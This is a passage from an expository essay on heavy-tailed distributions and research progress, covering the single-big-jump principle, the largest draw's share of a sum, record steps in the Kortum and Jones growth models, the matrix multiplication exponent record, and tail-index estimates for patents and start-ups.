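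When step sizes are exponentially distributed with mean 1, the formula in Majumdar and colleagues gives an exponentially distributed gap with mean 1/2. This is exactly half the expected lead among independent exponential draws with mean 1. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the highest position exceeds everything before it by an exponential amount with mean 1, and by symmetry it exceeds everything after it by another such amount. The gap is the smaller of these two amounts, so its mean is 1/2.

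Their formula for the timing implies that the two highest positions are consecutive in half of all long walks with exponential steps. But the average time between them grows without limit as the walk gets longer, because the walk occasionally falls a long way and returns to almost the same height much later.

The physicists use the random walk because it can be solved exactly, and they do not consider it realistic even for earthquakes, one of their intended applications. It also differs from research because a field seldom loses knowledge as easily as it gains it. But if every step goes up, the gap between the two highest positions is the latest step, which again does not grow with n. So when each result builds on the one before, a heavy tail can still produce an occasional very large gap, but a longer history does not widen the gap.

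## When one discovery outweighs all the others together

A discovery can be far ahead of the runner-up and still be a small part of the total. Under the power law with α = 2, the best of a thousand results is more than twice the second-best in a quarter of contests, but on average it makes up only about 3 per cent of the total. This comparison assumes that the values of discoveries can be added together, as separate cost savings can.

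When a sum of heavy-tailed draws is unusually large, the most likely cause is one very large draw. This principle, known as the single big jump, holds for the lognormal and for every power law. In an ordinary contest, however, the largest draw need not be a large part of the sum. For it to be a large part however many teams compete, the tail index must be below 1.

### The single big jump

Foss, Konstantopoulos and Zachary (2005), in *The principle of a single big jump*, define a distribution of positive draws as subexponential if, for any number of draws n from two upwards,

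P(total > x) ≈ n·T(x) for large x,

where the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as x grows. It is enough to check this for n = 2. The probability that the best draw exceeds x is also close to n·T(x) when T(x) is tiny. For subexponential draws, therefore,

P(total > x) ≈ P(M₁ > x) for large x.

Because all the draws are positive, the total exceeds x whenever the best draw does. If the total and the best draw are almost equally likely to exceed x, then nearly every total above x includes a single draw above x. All subexponential distributions are heavy-tailed, and they include the heavy-tailed distributions in common use: power laws, the lognormal, and distributions with tails such as e^(−√x).

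Two draws from the power law with α = 2 illustrate why the result holds. Their sum can exceed 100 in three ways. The first is that at least one draw exceeds 100 by itself, which has a probability of about 2 in 10,000. The second is that both exceed 50, which has a probability of 1 in 6.25 million, 1,250 times smaller. The third is that one draw falls a little short of 100 and the other makes up the difference. The other draw is below 10 in 99 per cent of cases, so the shortfall can rarely be more than 10, and a draw between 90 and 100 is only about a quarter as likely as one above 100. At higher thresholds, the tail probability changes proportionally less over the distance an ordinary draw can cover. If the sum has to exceed 10,000, a draw less than 10 below that level is only 0.2 per cent as likely as one above it.

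With many draws, a lot of moderate values could also add up to x. Pinelis (2021), in *Large Deviations Of Sums Mainly Due To Just One Summand*, rules this out for power-law tails with α between 0 and 2 by bounding the variance of the sum after removing all the large draws. By this proof, if a sum is unusually large, almost certainly exactly one draw exceeds x and the others together come to a negligible fraction of x.

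### How thin-tailed draws produce a large total

The sum of two exponential draws with mean 1 exceeds x with probability (1 + x)·e^(−x), while the larger draw exceeds x with probability about 2e^(−x). At x = 20, the sum is about ten times as likely as the larger draw to exceed x, and this ratio grows with x. So when the sum exceeds a high level, usually neither draw exceeds that level by itself.

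*A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (Lehtomaa, 2018) studies how two draws divide a given sum d. If f is the density of a draw, the likelihood that one draw is y and the other d − y is proportional to f(y)·f(d − y). For the exponential, this product is e^(−d) for every y, so all divisions of the sum are equally likely. For draws from the positive half of a normal curve, the product is largest when y is half of d. If two such draws add up to 10, an even split is about 70 billion times as likely as a split into 10 and 0. For the power law with α = 2, a sum of 100 is about 16,000 times as likely to consist of 99 and 1 as of 50 and 50.

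As d grows, one draw accounts for almost the whole sum if the tail is a power law, lognormal or e^(−√x), and each draw accounts for about half if the tail falls like that of the normal. Lehtomaa also found that a thin tail does not always lead to an even split. If the density is proportional to e^(−x−√x), the tail is thin, but one draw still accounts for almost all of a large sum. If it is proportional to e^(−x+√x), which is also thin-tailed, the two draws contribute equally to a large sum. The result depends on whether the logarithm of the density curves upwards or downwards for large x. This usually matches the division into heavy and thin tails, but not for tails very close to the exponential.

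The size of a sum of a thousand exponential draws doesn't affect how the sum is likely to be split among them. If the sum is 2,000 instead of the expected 1,000, all the draws tend to be twice as large as usual, and the best draw is still about 0.75 per cent of the sum on average.

The result depends heavily on what one knows about the draws. Klar (2024), in *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, supposes that both draws are known to be large. Two draws with the tail e^(−√x) are then almost equal, although one of them would make up nearly all of their sum if only the sum were known to be large. For power laws, the difference between the draws, divided by their sum, has the same distribution however large both draws are known to be. It averages 0.57 for α = 0.5 and 0.23 for α = 2. So if two research programmes have both produced something exceptional, the single big jump gives no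 reason to expect one result to dwarf the other.

### From many small excesses to one large draw

When there are many draws with a finite mean, the single big jump explains only the excess of the total over its expected value. Suppose a thousand draws follow a power law with α = 3. Their total averages 1,500 with a standard deviation of 27, and the typical best draw is 10. If the total is 1,610, one draw of about 110 would account for the excess of 110, but it would be only 7 per cent of the total.

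A total could also be 110 above average because many draws were slightly larger than usual. Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2023), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, examine when each explanation applies. They start from an earlier result by Nagaev for power-law tails with α above 2, under which the probability of a large excess x is approximately the sum of two terms:

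P(total exceeds its mean by x) ≈ P(Z > x/(σ√n)) + n·T(x).

Here Z is a standard normal variable and σ is the standard deviation of one draw. The first term covers the collective case, in which all the draws contribute, and the second covers a single big jump. The normal term is larger for moderate x, but it falls much faster than the power law as x increases. The single jump takes over when x reaches about

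σ·√((α − 2)·n·ln n),

which is √((α − 2)·ln n) standard deviations of the total. For α = 3 and a thousand draws, this gives 2.6 standard deviations. Setting the two terms equal directly gives about 2.9, because the simple formula leaves out slowly growing corrections.

In the example, a total of 1,555 is roughly four times as likely to come from many small excesses as from one big draw. At 1,580 the two explanations are about equally likely, and at 1,610 one big draw is more than twenty times as likely. Totals of 1,580 or more occur in fewer than one contest in 200. With a million draws, the simple formula gives a changeover at 3.7 standard deviations instead of 2.6, so one big draw becomes the more likely explanation only for even rarer totals.

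Berger and colleagues prove that, around the changeover, the best draw in the limit supplies either almost all of the excess or almost none, with probabilities given by the relative sizes of the two terms. If it supplies almost all of the excess (a big jump), the remaining n − 1 draws look like ordinary independent draws. If it supplies almost none, the large total comes from a shift in the distribution of all the draws. To find out which explanation applies, one could remove the best result and check whether the rest still adds up to more than usual.

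Physicists observe the same division in the zero-range process, a model in which particles hop between sites and the number of particles at each site has a heavy tail. Below a critical density, no site holds a noticeable fraction of the particles. Well above it, nearly all the surplus particles collect on a single site, while the other sites stay at about the critical density. Berger and colleagues use their theorems to calculate how large the surplus must be before it collects on one site.

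If α is below 2, every excess much larger than the usual fluctuations comes from one big draw rather than from many draws together. If α is above 2, the total follows a normal curve near its average, but the single big jump principle still applies to rare totals beyond the range where the normal approximation is accurate (Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni, 2019, *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling*). The principle holds even for a sum of two draws.

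### The largest draw's share in an ordinary contest

Without any condition on the total, the largest draw's share depends mainly on how fast that draw grows compared with the total. If the mean is finite, the total grows in proportion to the number of draws, n, while the largest draw grows only as ln n for an exponential distribution and as n^(1/α) for a power law. For a power law with α above 1, the share therefore falls roughly as n^(1/α − 1).

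The following table gives the average share, using the exact formula for the exponential and numerical approximations for the others.

| Distribution | Expected total, n = 1,000 | Average share of the largest draw, n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Exponential, mean 1 | 1,000 | 0.75% | 0.0014% |
| Standard lognormal | 1,650 | 1.7% | 0.008% |
| (b) Power law, α = 2 | 2,000 | 2.7% | 0.09% |
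| Power law, α = 1.5 | 3,000 | 7% | 0.8% |
| (c) Power law, α = 0.5 | infinite | 63% | 63% |

In (b), dividing the expected best draw, 56, by the expected total gives 2.8 per cent. This is slightly more than the best draw's true average share of the total, because an exceptionally large best draw also raises the total. According to Nguyen's *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (2018), Downey and Wright proved in 2007 that this error becomes negligible as n grows whenever α is above 1.

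The lognormal and both power laws with a finite mean satisfy the single big jump principle, but their largest draw is a small part of a typical total. In a field whose results followed the lognormal, the other 999 discoveries would add up to about 60 times the best one.

The best discovery's share of the total falls slowly when α is a little above 1. For α = 1.5, a thousandfold increase in the number of draws divides the share by roughly ten, compared with about thirty for α = 2. For α = 1.1, the same increase would eventually only halve it. A distribution with a finite mean could therefore look much like one with an infinite mean at any realistic number of teams.

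### Fluctuations of the total when the variance is infinite

A power law with α = 1.5 has a mean of 3 but an infinite variance. The total of a thousand draws averages 3,000, and nine times out of ten it falls between about 2,550 and 3,700. For a thousand exponential draws, the corresponding range is 950 to 1,050. The median total for α = 1.5 is about 2,870, which is below the average because a few very large totals raise the average.

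When the variance is finite, the total's usual fluctuations around its expected value grow as √n. When α is between 1 and 2, they grow as fast as the best draw. Nguyen cites a 1981 theorem by Bingham and Teugels showing that, in this range, the gap between the total and its expected value, divided by the best draw, converges to a fixed distribution as n grows. The best draw continues to affect whether the total is above or below average, even though its share of the total tends to zero.

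When α = 1.5, going from a thousand draws to a million narrows the range of the total, relative to its mean, by a factor of about ten. With a finite variance, the factor would be 32. Two research fields with this α and a thousand results each could therefore easily differ by 20 per cent in total output through luck alone, and one or two results would account for much of the difference.

Some insurance losses appear to have tails of this kind. Klar examined 2,167 large fire insurance claims from Denmark and found them compatible with an α between about 1.1 and 1.8. Earlier analyses of the same claims had put α between 1.4 and 2. In that range an insurer can calculate an average claim, but the total for a given year depends heavily on the largest fire.

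### Darling's theorem for a tail index below 1

If α is below 1, the best draw grows faster than n, and the sum grows at the same rate as the best draw. Darling (1952), in *The influence of the maximum term*, studied the ratio of the total to the largest draw. For α between 0 and 1, this ratio settles into a fixed distribution as n grows, and its average tends to

1/(1 − α).

Running example (c), with α = 0.5, shows where this formula comes from. Suppose the best of the thousand draws is m. The other 999 follow the same power law cut off at m, and their average value works out to exactly √m. On average they add up to 999·√m, so the total divided by m averages

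1 + 999/√m = 1 + 999·T(m).

The chance T(M₁) that a fresh draw would beat the best averages 1/1,001, so the average ratio of the total to the best is 1 + 999/1,001, or just under 2. If the best draw is at its typical value of a million, the others average about 1,000 and add up to about another million. For other values of α below 1, the remaining draws add up to about α/(1 − α) times the best on average, and adding 1 for the best itself gives Darling's 1/(1 − α).

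When α = 0.5, the largest draw's average share of the total is 63 per cent, according to a formula that Nguyen derives for the limiting distribution. This is more than 1/2, the inverse of the average ratio of the total to the largest draw. Contests in which the total is five or ten times the largest draw raise the average ratio a great deal, but each can lower the average share only a little.

The total is even less predictable for α = 0.5 than for α = 1.5. Nine times out of ten, the sum of a thousand draws lies between about 400,000 and 400 million. The median sum is around 3.5 million, although half of the individual draws are below 4.

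### The limiting shares

When α is below 1, the largest draw's share of the total does not shrink toward zero as n grows. This share is random, with a distribution that depends only on α. It can be small, so one draw does not always dominate the total.

The shares of all the draws, listed from largest to smallest, approach the Poisson–Dirichlet distribution, a random way of cutting a whole into infinitely many pieces. *Limit Theorems Associated With The Pitman-Yor Process* (2016) constructs the pieces from events that happen at random times, with independent exponential waiting times of mean 1 between them. Each piece is the time of one event raised to the power −1/α, divided by the sum of these powers over all the events. The earliest event gives the largest share, the next event the second-largest, and so on.

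If the events happened at times 1, 2, 3 and so on, the sizes for α = 0.5 would be 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. These add up to about 1.64, so the four largest shares would be 61, 15, 7 and 4 per cent. The real shares vary widely around these values, mainly because the first event can come very early or rather late. If it comes at time 0.1 instead of 1, its size is 100, and the largest draw makes up nearly all of the total.

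Bhamidi, van der Hofstad and Hooghiemstra (2018), in *Extreme value theory, Poisson-Dirichlet distributions and FPP on random networks*, use these shares to describe networks in which a few hubs have most of the connections. They cite a formula for averages over all the shares. At most one draw can have more than half of the total, so the same formula gives the probability that the largest outweighs all the others together:

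P(M₁ > sum of all the other draws) → sin(πα)/(πα).

| Tail index α | Average of total/largest | Average share of the largest | Chance that the largest outweighs all the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 93% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 63% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 45% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 22% | 11% |

The chance that the largest discovery outweighs all the others combined is one half when α is about 0.6. For α between 0.6 and 1, the mean is infinite, but the largest discovery is usually smaller than the others combined. Even for α = 0.5, the largest discovery makes up less than half of the total in more than a third of contests, and over 90 per cent in only about a fifth.

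The sum of the squared shares measures concentration without singling out the largest draw. It is the probability that two randomly chosen units of the total belong to the same draw. Bhamidi and colleagues show that it averages 1 − α, so with α = 0.5, two randomly chosen units of research value would come from the same discovery half of the time.

### Conditions for a share of zero or one

Nguyen proves that a smaller α always gives the largest draw a bigger share, in the limit of many draws. The question arose from mobile phone networks, where the strongest signal reaching a phone carries the call and all other signals are interference. A heavier tail in signal strength therefore improves reception.

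As α falls towards 0, the share approaches 1. For a fixed distribution, the share tends to 1 as the number of draws grows only if the tail is heavier than any power law. The exact condition is that T is slowly varying, which means that T(cx)/T(x) tends to 1 as x grows, for every fixed c > 0. Darling proved that this condition is sufficient, and Maller and Resnick proved in 1984 that it is also necessary. The log-Pareto distribution meets it. If T(x) = 1/ln x, the best of a thousand draws is typically around e^1000, a number with 435 digits, and the second-best is around e^500. It's hard to think of a measure of research quality that could vary so much.

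For some irregular tails, the largest draw dominates at certain sample sizes but not at others. In *Subsequential Version of Breiman's Conjecture*, Pavlenkov (2026) constructs a tail that is slowly varying except at sudden drops, where it halves. The drops are so far apart that, for suitable sample sizes in between, the largest draw makes up almost the whole total. The paper's theorem identifies exactly which sequences of sample sizes have this property for a given tail.

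At the other extreme, O'Brien showed in 1980 that the largest draw's share of the total tends to zero with certainty, as draws accumulate, if and only if the mean is finite. A power law with α = 1 is on the boundary. Its mean is infinite, and the median share of its largest draw is roughly 17 per cent among a thousand draws and 9 per cent among a million. The share tends to zero in the sense that the chance of a large share at any given number of draws n shrinks as n grows. But as draws accumulate, a new record will still occasionally make up a noticeable share of the total.

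The digits of continued fractions, a way of writing numbers as nested fractions, have a tail of this kind. *On the extremal theory of continued fractions* considers the sum of the first N digits of a typical number. For large N, the largest digit is a negligible part of this sum, and so are the hundred largest together. But the √N largest digits, or the top thousand out of a million, make up about half of it.

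Data may suggest an α below 1 even when the far tail is thinner than that. Klar examined 40 losses from wind catastrophes, each of at least two million dollars, for which estimates of α under a power law ranged from 0.605 to 0.791. Earlier tests had found no evidence against the power law. Klar's measure, based on the relative differences between pairs of losses, corresponded to α = 0.79 for the full data, 1.26 for the 15 largest losses and 2.89 for the 10 largest. Under a true power law, the three values would have been about the same. Ten losses are too few to determine α, but the pattern suggests that the fit to all 40 overstated the share of total losses that a future record loss would account for.

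## From a lead to a step in progress

Whether the best discovery's lead or its share of the total matters in a field depends on how the field's discoveries combine. A hospital that finds a cheaper supplier of gloves and another of syringes keeps both savings, so the value of its discoveries is their total. But when a programmer finds a faster sorting algorithm, it replaces the old one, so only the best discovery counts.

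### Replacement, addition and multiplication

If each discovery replaces the last, progress equals the best draw. If discoveries add, progress equals the sum of the draws. If they multiply, the logarithm of progress equals the sum of the draws' logarithms. For example, three changes that each halve a program's running time together make it eight times as fast.

How much the largest of the thousand draws in running example (c), with α = 0.5, contributes to progress depends on how the draws combine. If their values add, the largest draw averages 63 per cent of the total. If each draw is a factor by which a discovery multiplies performance, the logarithms are exponential, and the largest logarithm averages 0.75 per cent of their total. If each draw replaces the current one when it is better, only the best remains in use at the end. The k-th draw is the best so far with probability 1/k, so on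 average only about 7.5 of the thousand are ever in use.

### The size of a step

Suppose results arrive one at a time. When a new best appears, the old best becomes the second-best, so the lead at that moment equals the step, the amount by which the best result improves.

If the old best is s, the step follows the same law as the lead over a second-best draw of s. For exponential draws with mean 1, it averages 1, however high s is. For a power law with α above 1, the ratio of the new best to the old averages α/(α − 1), and subtracting the old best gives

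mean step = s/(α − 1).

*Innovation as a search process*, a short note on growth theory, derives the same formula by integrating over the density. The mean step is half the old best when α = 3, equal to the old best when α = 2, and infinite when α ≤ 1.

The mean step is well above the typical one. For α = 2, half of all new bests improve on the old one by less than 41 per cent. The natural logarithm of the best rises by 1/α per step on average, so over a long series of steps with α = 2, the best grows by a factor of about 1.65 per step, which is less than the mean of 2.

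For other tails, the mean step changes with the level already reached. A normal draw that beats an old best of 3 standard deviations does so by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, and one that beats an old best of 5 does so by 0.19. Lognormal steps, like the lognormal lead, grow in absolute size but shrink as a percentage.

The tail does not affect how often steps occur. On average, the first thousand draws contain about 7.5 new bests, and the next 999,000 contain only about 6.9 more.

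### Why the lead at a fixed date differs from the step

After a new best appears, later draws can fall between it and the runner-up, which is at first the old best. Each such draw becomes the new runner-up and shrinks the lead, but the step stays the same. The lead cannot grow until another new best appears.

A best set by a large step also tends to last longer. If the current best is x, each further draw beats it with probability T(x), so it lasts for 1/T(x) draws on average. Under the exponential with mean 1, a best one unit higher lasts 2.7 times as long. Under the power law with α = 2, a best that doubled the old one lasts four times as long as one that barely beat it. Someone who looks at a field on an arbitrary date is therefore more likely to find it in the long period after a large step.

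For exponential draws, both effects have an exact size. Suppose a fraction u of many draws came before the current best. Each lower-ranked draw then came before it with probability u. The old best is the present second-best with probability u, the present third-best with probability u(1 − u), and so on. Since the top spacings average 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the expected step is

1 + (1 − u)/2 + (1 − u)²/3 + … = −ln u/(1 − u).

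The current best is equally likely to have come at any point u in the sequence, and its original margin averaged over u is π²/6, or about 1.64. The lead at the same date averages 1, so later draws have reduced the original margin by about 0.64 on average.

A step occurring now also averages 1, the same as the lead at a fixed date. The two agree in general because whether the latest of n draws is the largest has no bearing on the gap between the top two values. A step at draw n therefore has the same distribution as the lead among n draws, so the earlier formulas for the lead also give the sizes of new steps.

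The steps that produced today's best results tend to be larger than the typical step. With α = 2, a new best is more than twice the old one 25 per cent of the time. But at a fixed date after many draws, the current best was more than twice its predecessor 46 per cent of the time. A historian who measured how far today's leading technologies had surpassed their predecessors would therefore overestimate the typical step.

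### Kortum's model with power-law draws

Economists have used steps of this kind to explain long-run growth. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), an early version of Kortum's 1997 model, starts from three trends in the United States: industry employed many more research scientists and engineers than before, productivity kept growing, and the number of patents from domestic inventors hardly changed.

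In the model, researchers draw ideas for improving existing products, and they can patent an idea only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. As quality rises, researchers need more draws to find a new best, so a constant flow of patents requires ever more research. That constant flow produces steady percentage growth only if patents bring the same average percentage improvement at every level of quality. Kortum shows that this requires a power law.

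The best result then grows at 1/α times the growth rate of the total number of draws. If the total number of draws grows by 4 per cent a year and α is 2, the best result grows by 2 per cent a year.

For a single product, that growth is very uneven. A new best appears about once every 25 years and doubles quality on average. Kortum assumes a continuum of products, so the jumps average out and the economy as a whole grows smoothly. A broad index can therefore rise smoothly even when individual technologies improve in large steps.

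With a fixed number of researchers, new bests would become rarer and growth would fade to zero. *Innovation as a search process* avoids this by assuming that researchers learn where to look, so that the lowest possible draw rises in proportion to the current best. If the lowest draw is always half of the current best and α is 2, one draw in four is a new best at any level of quality. Learning where to look makes steps more frequent but leaves their mean size at 1/(α − 1) of the old best.

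When Kortum chose parameters to match econometric estimates of how research affects productivity, industrial research in his model accounted for only 10 to 20 per cent of observed productivity growth.

### Jones's model with thin-tailed draws

When draws come from an exponential distribution, exponential growth in their number adds a constant amount to the best result each year, so percentage growth fades. Jones restores steady growth by making the number of draws rise much faster. A recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N possible recipes. The best of 2^N exponential draws is about ln(2^N), or 0.69·N. If the number of ingredients grows by 2 per cent a year, the quality of the best recipe does too.

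With 20 ingredients there are about a million recipes, and the best typically has a quality of about 14. With 40 ingredients there are about a trillion, and the best is about 28. The mean step is 1 at both levels, so as a share of the best quality it falls from 7 per cent to less than 4 per cent. Doubling quality from 14 to 28 takes about 14 steps on average, and the next doubling takes about 28. In Kortum's model with α = 2, every doubling takes about 1.4 steps.

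Jones's result does not hold for every distribution in the Gumbel class. With normal draws, quality grows at half the growth rate of the number of ingredients. With lognormal draws, a combinatorial increase in recipes makes the growth rate of quality rise exponentially.

Nobody could test a trillion recipes one by one. Jones suggests that people may be able to discard most bad ones quickly, as chess grandmasters do with lines of play. The model treats recipes as independent draws even when they share most of their ingredients, and Jones leaves correlated draws to later research.

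The two models differ on whether a constant number of patents a year is enough for steady growth. It is enough if steps are a constant percentage on average, but the number has to keep rising if steps shrink as a percentage. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model. By 2019 the annual number was 186,000 for American inventors and 390,000 in total. A measure of breakthrough patents, which uses patent text to identify those that were both novel and influential, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century.

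Jones concludes that the data fit small steps better, but notes that legal changes may have altered what counts as a patent. The conclusion also depends on the number of products, which Kortum's model holds fixed. If the number of products had grown, total patents could have risen even with a constant flow of large steps for each product.

### Units and lumpy progress

Whether steps look large or small also depends on the unit of measurement. For example, if quality is exponentially distributed, it has a thin tail, but e raised to the power of quality follows a power law. Suppose that successive best results score 5, 6, 7 and 8, and that their usefulness is e raised to the power of the score. The three steps in score are equal, but usefulness rises from 148 to 403, 1,097 and then 2,981, so the last step accounts for two-thirds of the total gain in usefulness.

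A milder change of unit can also change the mean step. If the diameters of telescope mirrors followed a power law with α = 2, their areas, which grow as the square of the diameter, would follow a power law with α = 1. The mean step would be 100 per cent in diameter and infinite in area.

Changing the unit in this way changes the sizes of the steps, but not which result is best or when a new best appears. A claim that progress is lumpy therefore needs a stated unit. When discoveries add, the unit must be additive, such as money saved. When they multiply, logarithms are the natural choice. When they replace each other, the draws don't determine the unit, and the choice depends on how people want to use the results.

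### The record for multiplying matrices

The usual method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ arithmetic operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can achieve, up to an arbitrarily small margin. Since 1969, researchers have repeatedly lowered the best known upper bound on this exponent.

*A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lists the main records up to 2026. The table combines this list with the new bounds from OpenAI. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) dates the OpenAI bounds to late September and 2 October 2026. The August 2026 record comes from *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026). The years are publication years, and some results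 circulated earlier.

| Date | Found by | Exponent at most | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.8074 | 0.193 |
| 1978 | Pan | 2.796 | 0.011 |
| 1979 | Bini and colleagues | 2.7799 | 0.016 |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 | 0.258 |
| 1982 | Romani | 2.517 | 0.005 |
| 1982 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.4955 | 0.021 |
| 1986 | Strassen | 2.479 | 0.017 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.37548 | 0.104 |
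| 2010 | Stothers | 2.37369 | 0.0018 |
| 2012 | Vassilevska Williams | 2.3729 | 0.0008 |
| 2014 | Le Gall | 2.372864 | 0.00004 |
| 2021 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | 2.372860 | 0.000004 |
| 2023 | Duan, Wu and Zhou | 2.371866 | 0.0010 |
| 2024 | Vassilevska Williams and colleagues | 2.371552 | 0.0003 |
| 2025 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 | 0.0002 |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 | 0.0002 |
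| September 2026 | OpenAI | 2.258 | 0.113 |
| 2 October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 | 0.008 |

OpenAI made the results public on 6 October 2026 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced a large collection of mathematics from an internal model. A paper by Zadeh dated the same day lowered the August record by 0.00002. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, and Maier reports that the company formalised this value in the proof-checking language Lean. If the exponent is 9/4, no further step is possible. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

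OpenAI's two bounds together lowered the exponent by 0.121, about 28 times as much as all the improvements between 1990 and August 2026 combined. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), François Le Gall, who held the record from 2014, had described the gains since 1987 as small and extremely difficult to obtain. Still, Schönhage's step in 1981 and Strassen's in 1969 were larger than OpenAI's. If OpenAI's two bounds count as one step, four steps make up 90 per cent of the exponent's fall from 3 to 2.25.

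Progress in the exponent therefore came in uneven steps, and OpenAI contributed 16 per cent of the total. Its share is much smaller when progress is measured by the number of operations. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, and ignoring constant factors, the count falls from a billion at exponent 3 to about 5.6 million at 2.25. Strassen's first step supplies 74 per cent of that saving and OpenAI's two bounds supply 0.7 per cent. OpenAI's bounds have not yet reduced actual running time. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave an explicit algorithm with the same exponent and noted that its constant factors are enormous.

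Pass's construction also shows that a single idea can contain many possible steps. It computes c + 2 products of polynomials with only c multiplications, at the cost of making the polynomials slightly longer. Repeating this in many variables multiplies the saving, and a further construction turns it into a method for multiplying matrices. For each whole number c of at least 2, the method reaches any exponent above

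1.5·ln(1 + 3/(c − 1))/ln(1 + 2/c).

This limit is 2.367 for c = 10, already below the old record, and 2.261 for c = 100. It approaches 2.25 as c grows. If someone had published the cases c = 10, 11, 12 and so on one at a time, the same idea would have produced a long series of smaller steps.

The draws in this record were far from independent. Dupont and colleagues write that every improvement of the past 40 years relied on the laser method, an indirect way of designing such algorithms. Recent records came from solving the same optimisation problem better or on a larger scale. Dupont and colleagues increased the number of adjustable parameters from about 25,000 to 7 million, then used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's AI system for improving programs, to refine their search. OpenAI instead started from polynomial multiplication. The small steps before October were refinements of one approach,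 and their sizes indicated little about what a different approach might achieve.

This record was chosen as an example because of its jump, so it cannot show how common such jumps are. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a partial catalogue of the October release, lists the matrix result as one of 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science alone. According to OpenAI, the average result in the release used computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. A model that can attempt many open problems with that much computing power for each adds many draws at once, and it may also draw from a better distribution than earlier researchers did. Either change could produce a jump without a heavy tail.

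OpenAI's lead in the exponent fell from 0.121 to zero within a month of the release, because others could by then match its exponent of 2.25. Shpilka (2026) published an algorithm on 27 October in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and three days later Pass published a proof that generalised part of OpenAI's construction.

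## How heavy the tails of real discoveries are

The matrix multiplication record is a single case, but economists have estimated α from hundreds of patents, start-ups and drugs. Most of their estimates are below 1. However, a lognormal fits much of the same data at least as well as a power law, and whether the expected lead is finite can depend on which distribution is used.

### Estimating a tail index

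If draws follow a power law above some threshold, the logarithm of a draw divided by the threshold is exponential with mean 1/α. The Hill estimator, the most popular method, takes the k + 1 largest draws, uses the smallest of them as the threshold, and averages the logarithms for the other k:

1/α ≈ [ln(M₁/Mₖ₊₁) + ln(M₂/Mₖ₊₁) + … + ln(Mₖ/Mₖ₊₁)]/k.

Suppose the four largest draws are 400, 150, 110 and 100. Dividing each of the top three by the fourth and taking logarithms gives 1.39, 0.41 and 0.10. Their average is 0.63, and the estimate of α is the reciprocal, 1.6. Its standard error is roughly α/√k, where k is the number of draws above the threshold. Here k is 3, so the standard error is about 0.9. Reducing it to 10 per cent of α takes about a hundred draws above the threshold.

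A lower threshold includes more draws, but these may come from the body of the distribution, where the power law no longer holds. The estimate also depends on the zero point of the scale. If every draw in the example were 100 higher, the estimate would rise from 1.6 to 2.5. With inventions, measuring value before instead of after development costs could cause such a shift. Aban and Meerschaert, in *Shifted Hill's Estimator for Heavy Tails*, modify the estimator to remove this dependence.

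Rojo and Ott (2010), in *Testing for Tail Behavior Using Extreme Spacings*, use the lead to test for a heavy tail. If the tail is close to exponential, the lead multiplied by the tail's rate of decay roughly follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. They estimate the rate from the data and treat a product above about 3 as evidence of a heavier tail at the 5 per cent level. Because a single lead varies so much, they also split the data into blocks and use the lead within each block, which makes the test much better at detecting heavy tails. But the lead grows without limit under both the lognormal and the power law, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

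### Why a lognormal can pass for a power law

A lognormal has no tail index, but the Hill estimator still produces a number for it, and Rojo and Ott caution that nothing in the output reveals the mistake. For a very large sample from the standard lognormal, the estimate is about 1.7 from the top quarter of the draws, 2.1 from the top tenth and 3.0 from the top hundredth. A true power law would give the same value each time. But with a thousand draws, the top hundredth contains only ten, and the last estimate has a standard error of about 0.9, so the rise from 2.1 to 3.0 could easily be chance.

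Even telling power-law tails from exponential ones may take tens or hundreds of thousands of observations, according to work by Heyde and Kou that Rojo and Ott cite. Klar points out that a statistical test's failure to reject the power law does not prove that it holds.

Dividing these numbers by σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, gives the estimates for other lognormals. With σ = 2.5, the top tenth gives an α of about 0.84, so the lognormal looks like a power law with an infinite mean.

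Under a power law with α = 0.84, the expected lead is infinite. Under the lognormal with σ = 2.5, the expected lead among a thousand draws is about 155 times the average draw. The average relative leads are closer, at 0.54 for the power law and 0.42 for the lognormal. With a million draws, the lognormal's average relative lead would fall to about 0.33, while the power law's would still be 0.54.

### Patents, start-ups and drugs

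Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, compared eight data sets on what innovations earned. Some of the data are estimates of value that the owners of German and American inventions gave in surveys and interviews. These inventions all had German patents applied for in 1977, and the owners had paid the fees to keep the patents in force for the full term. The other data are royalties, gains on venture capital investments, share values and discounted profits.

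Scherer and colleagues estimated α by regressing the log of each innovation's rank on the log of its value, in most cases using roughly the most valuable quarter of the sample.

| Data | Sample size | Top tenth's share of total value | α in the right tail | Observations used for α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | 772 | 88% | 0.87 | 81 |
| US-origin patents | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 | 63 |
| Harvard patent royalties | 118 | 84% | 0.71 | 30 |
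| Royalties at six universities, 1991–94 | 350–466 a year | 92–93% | 0.61–0.65 | 153–233 |
| Start-ups, Venture Economics | 383 | 62% | 0.97 | 136 |
| Start-ups, Horsley Keogh | 670 | 59% | 0.90 | 285 |
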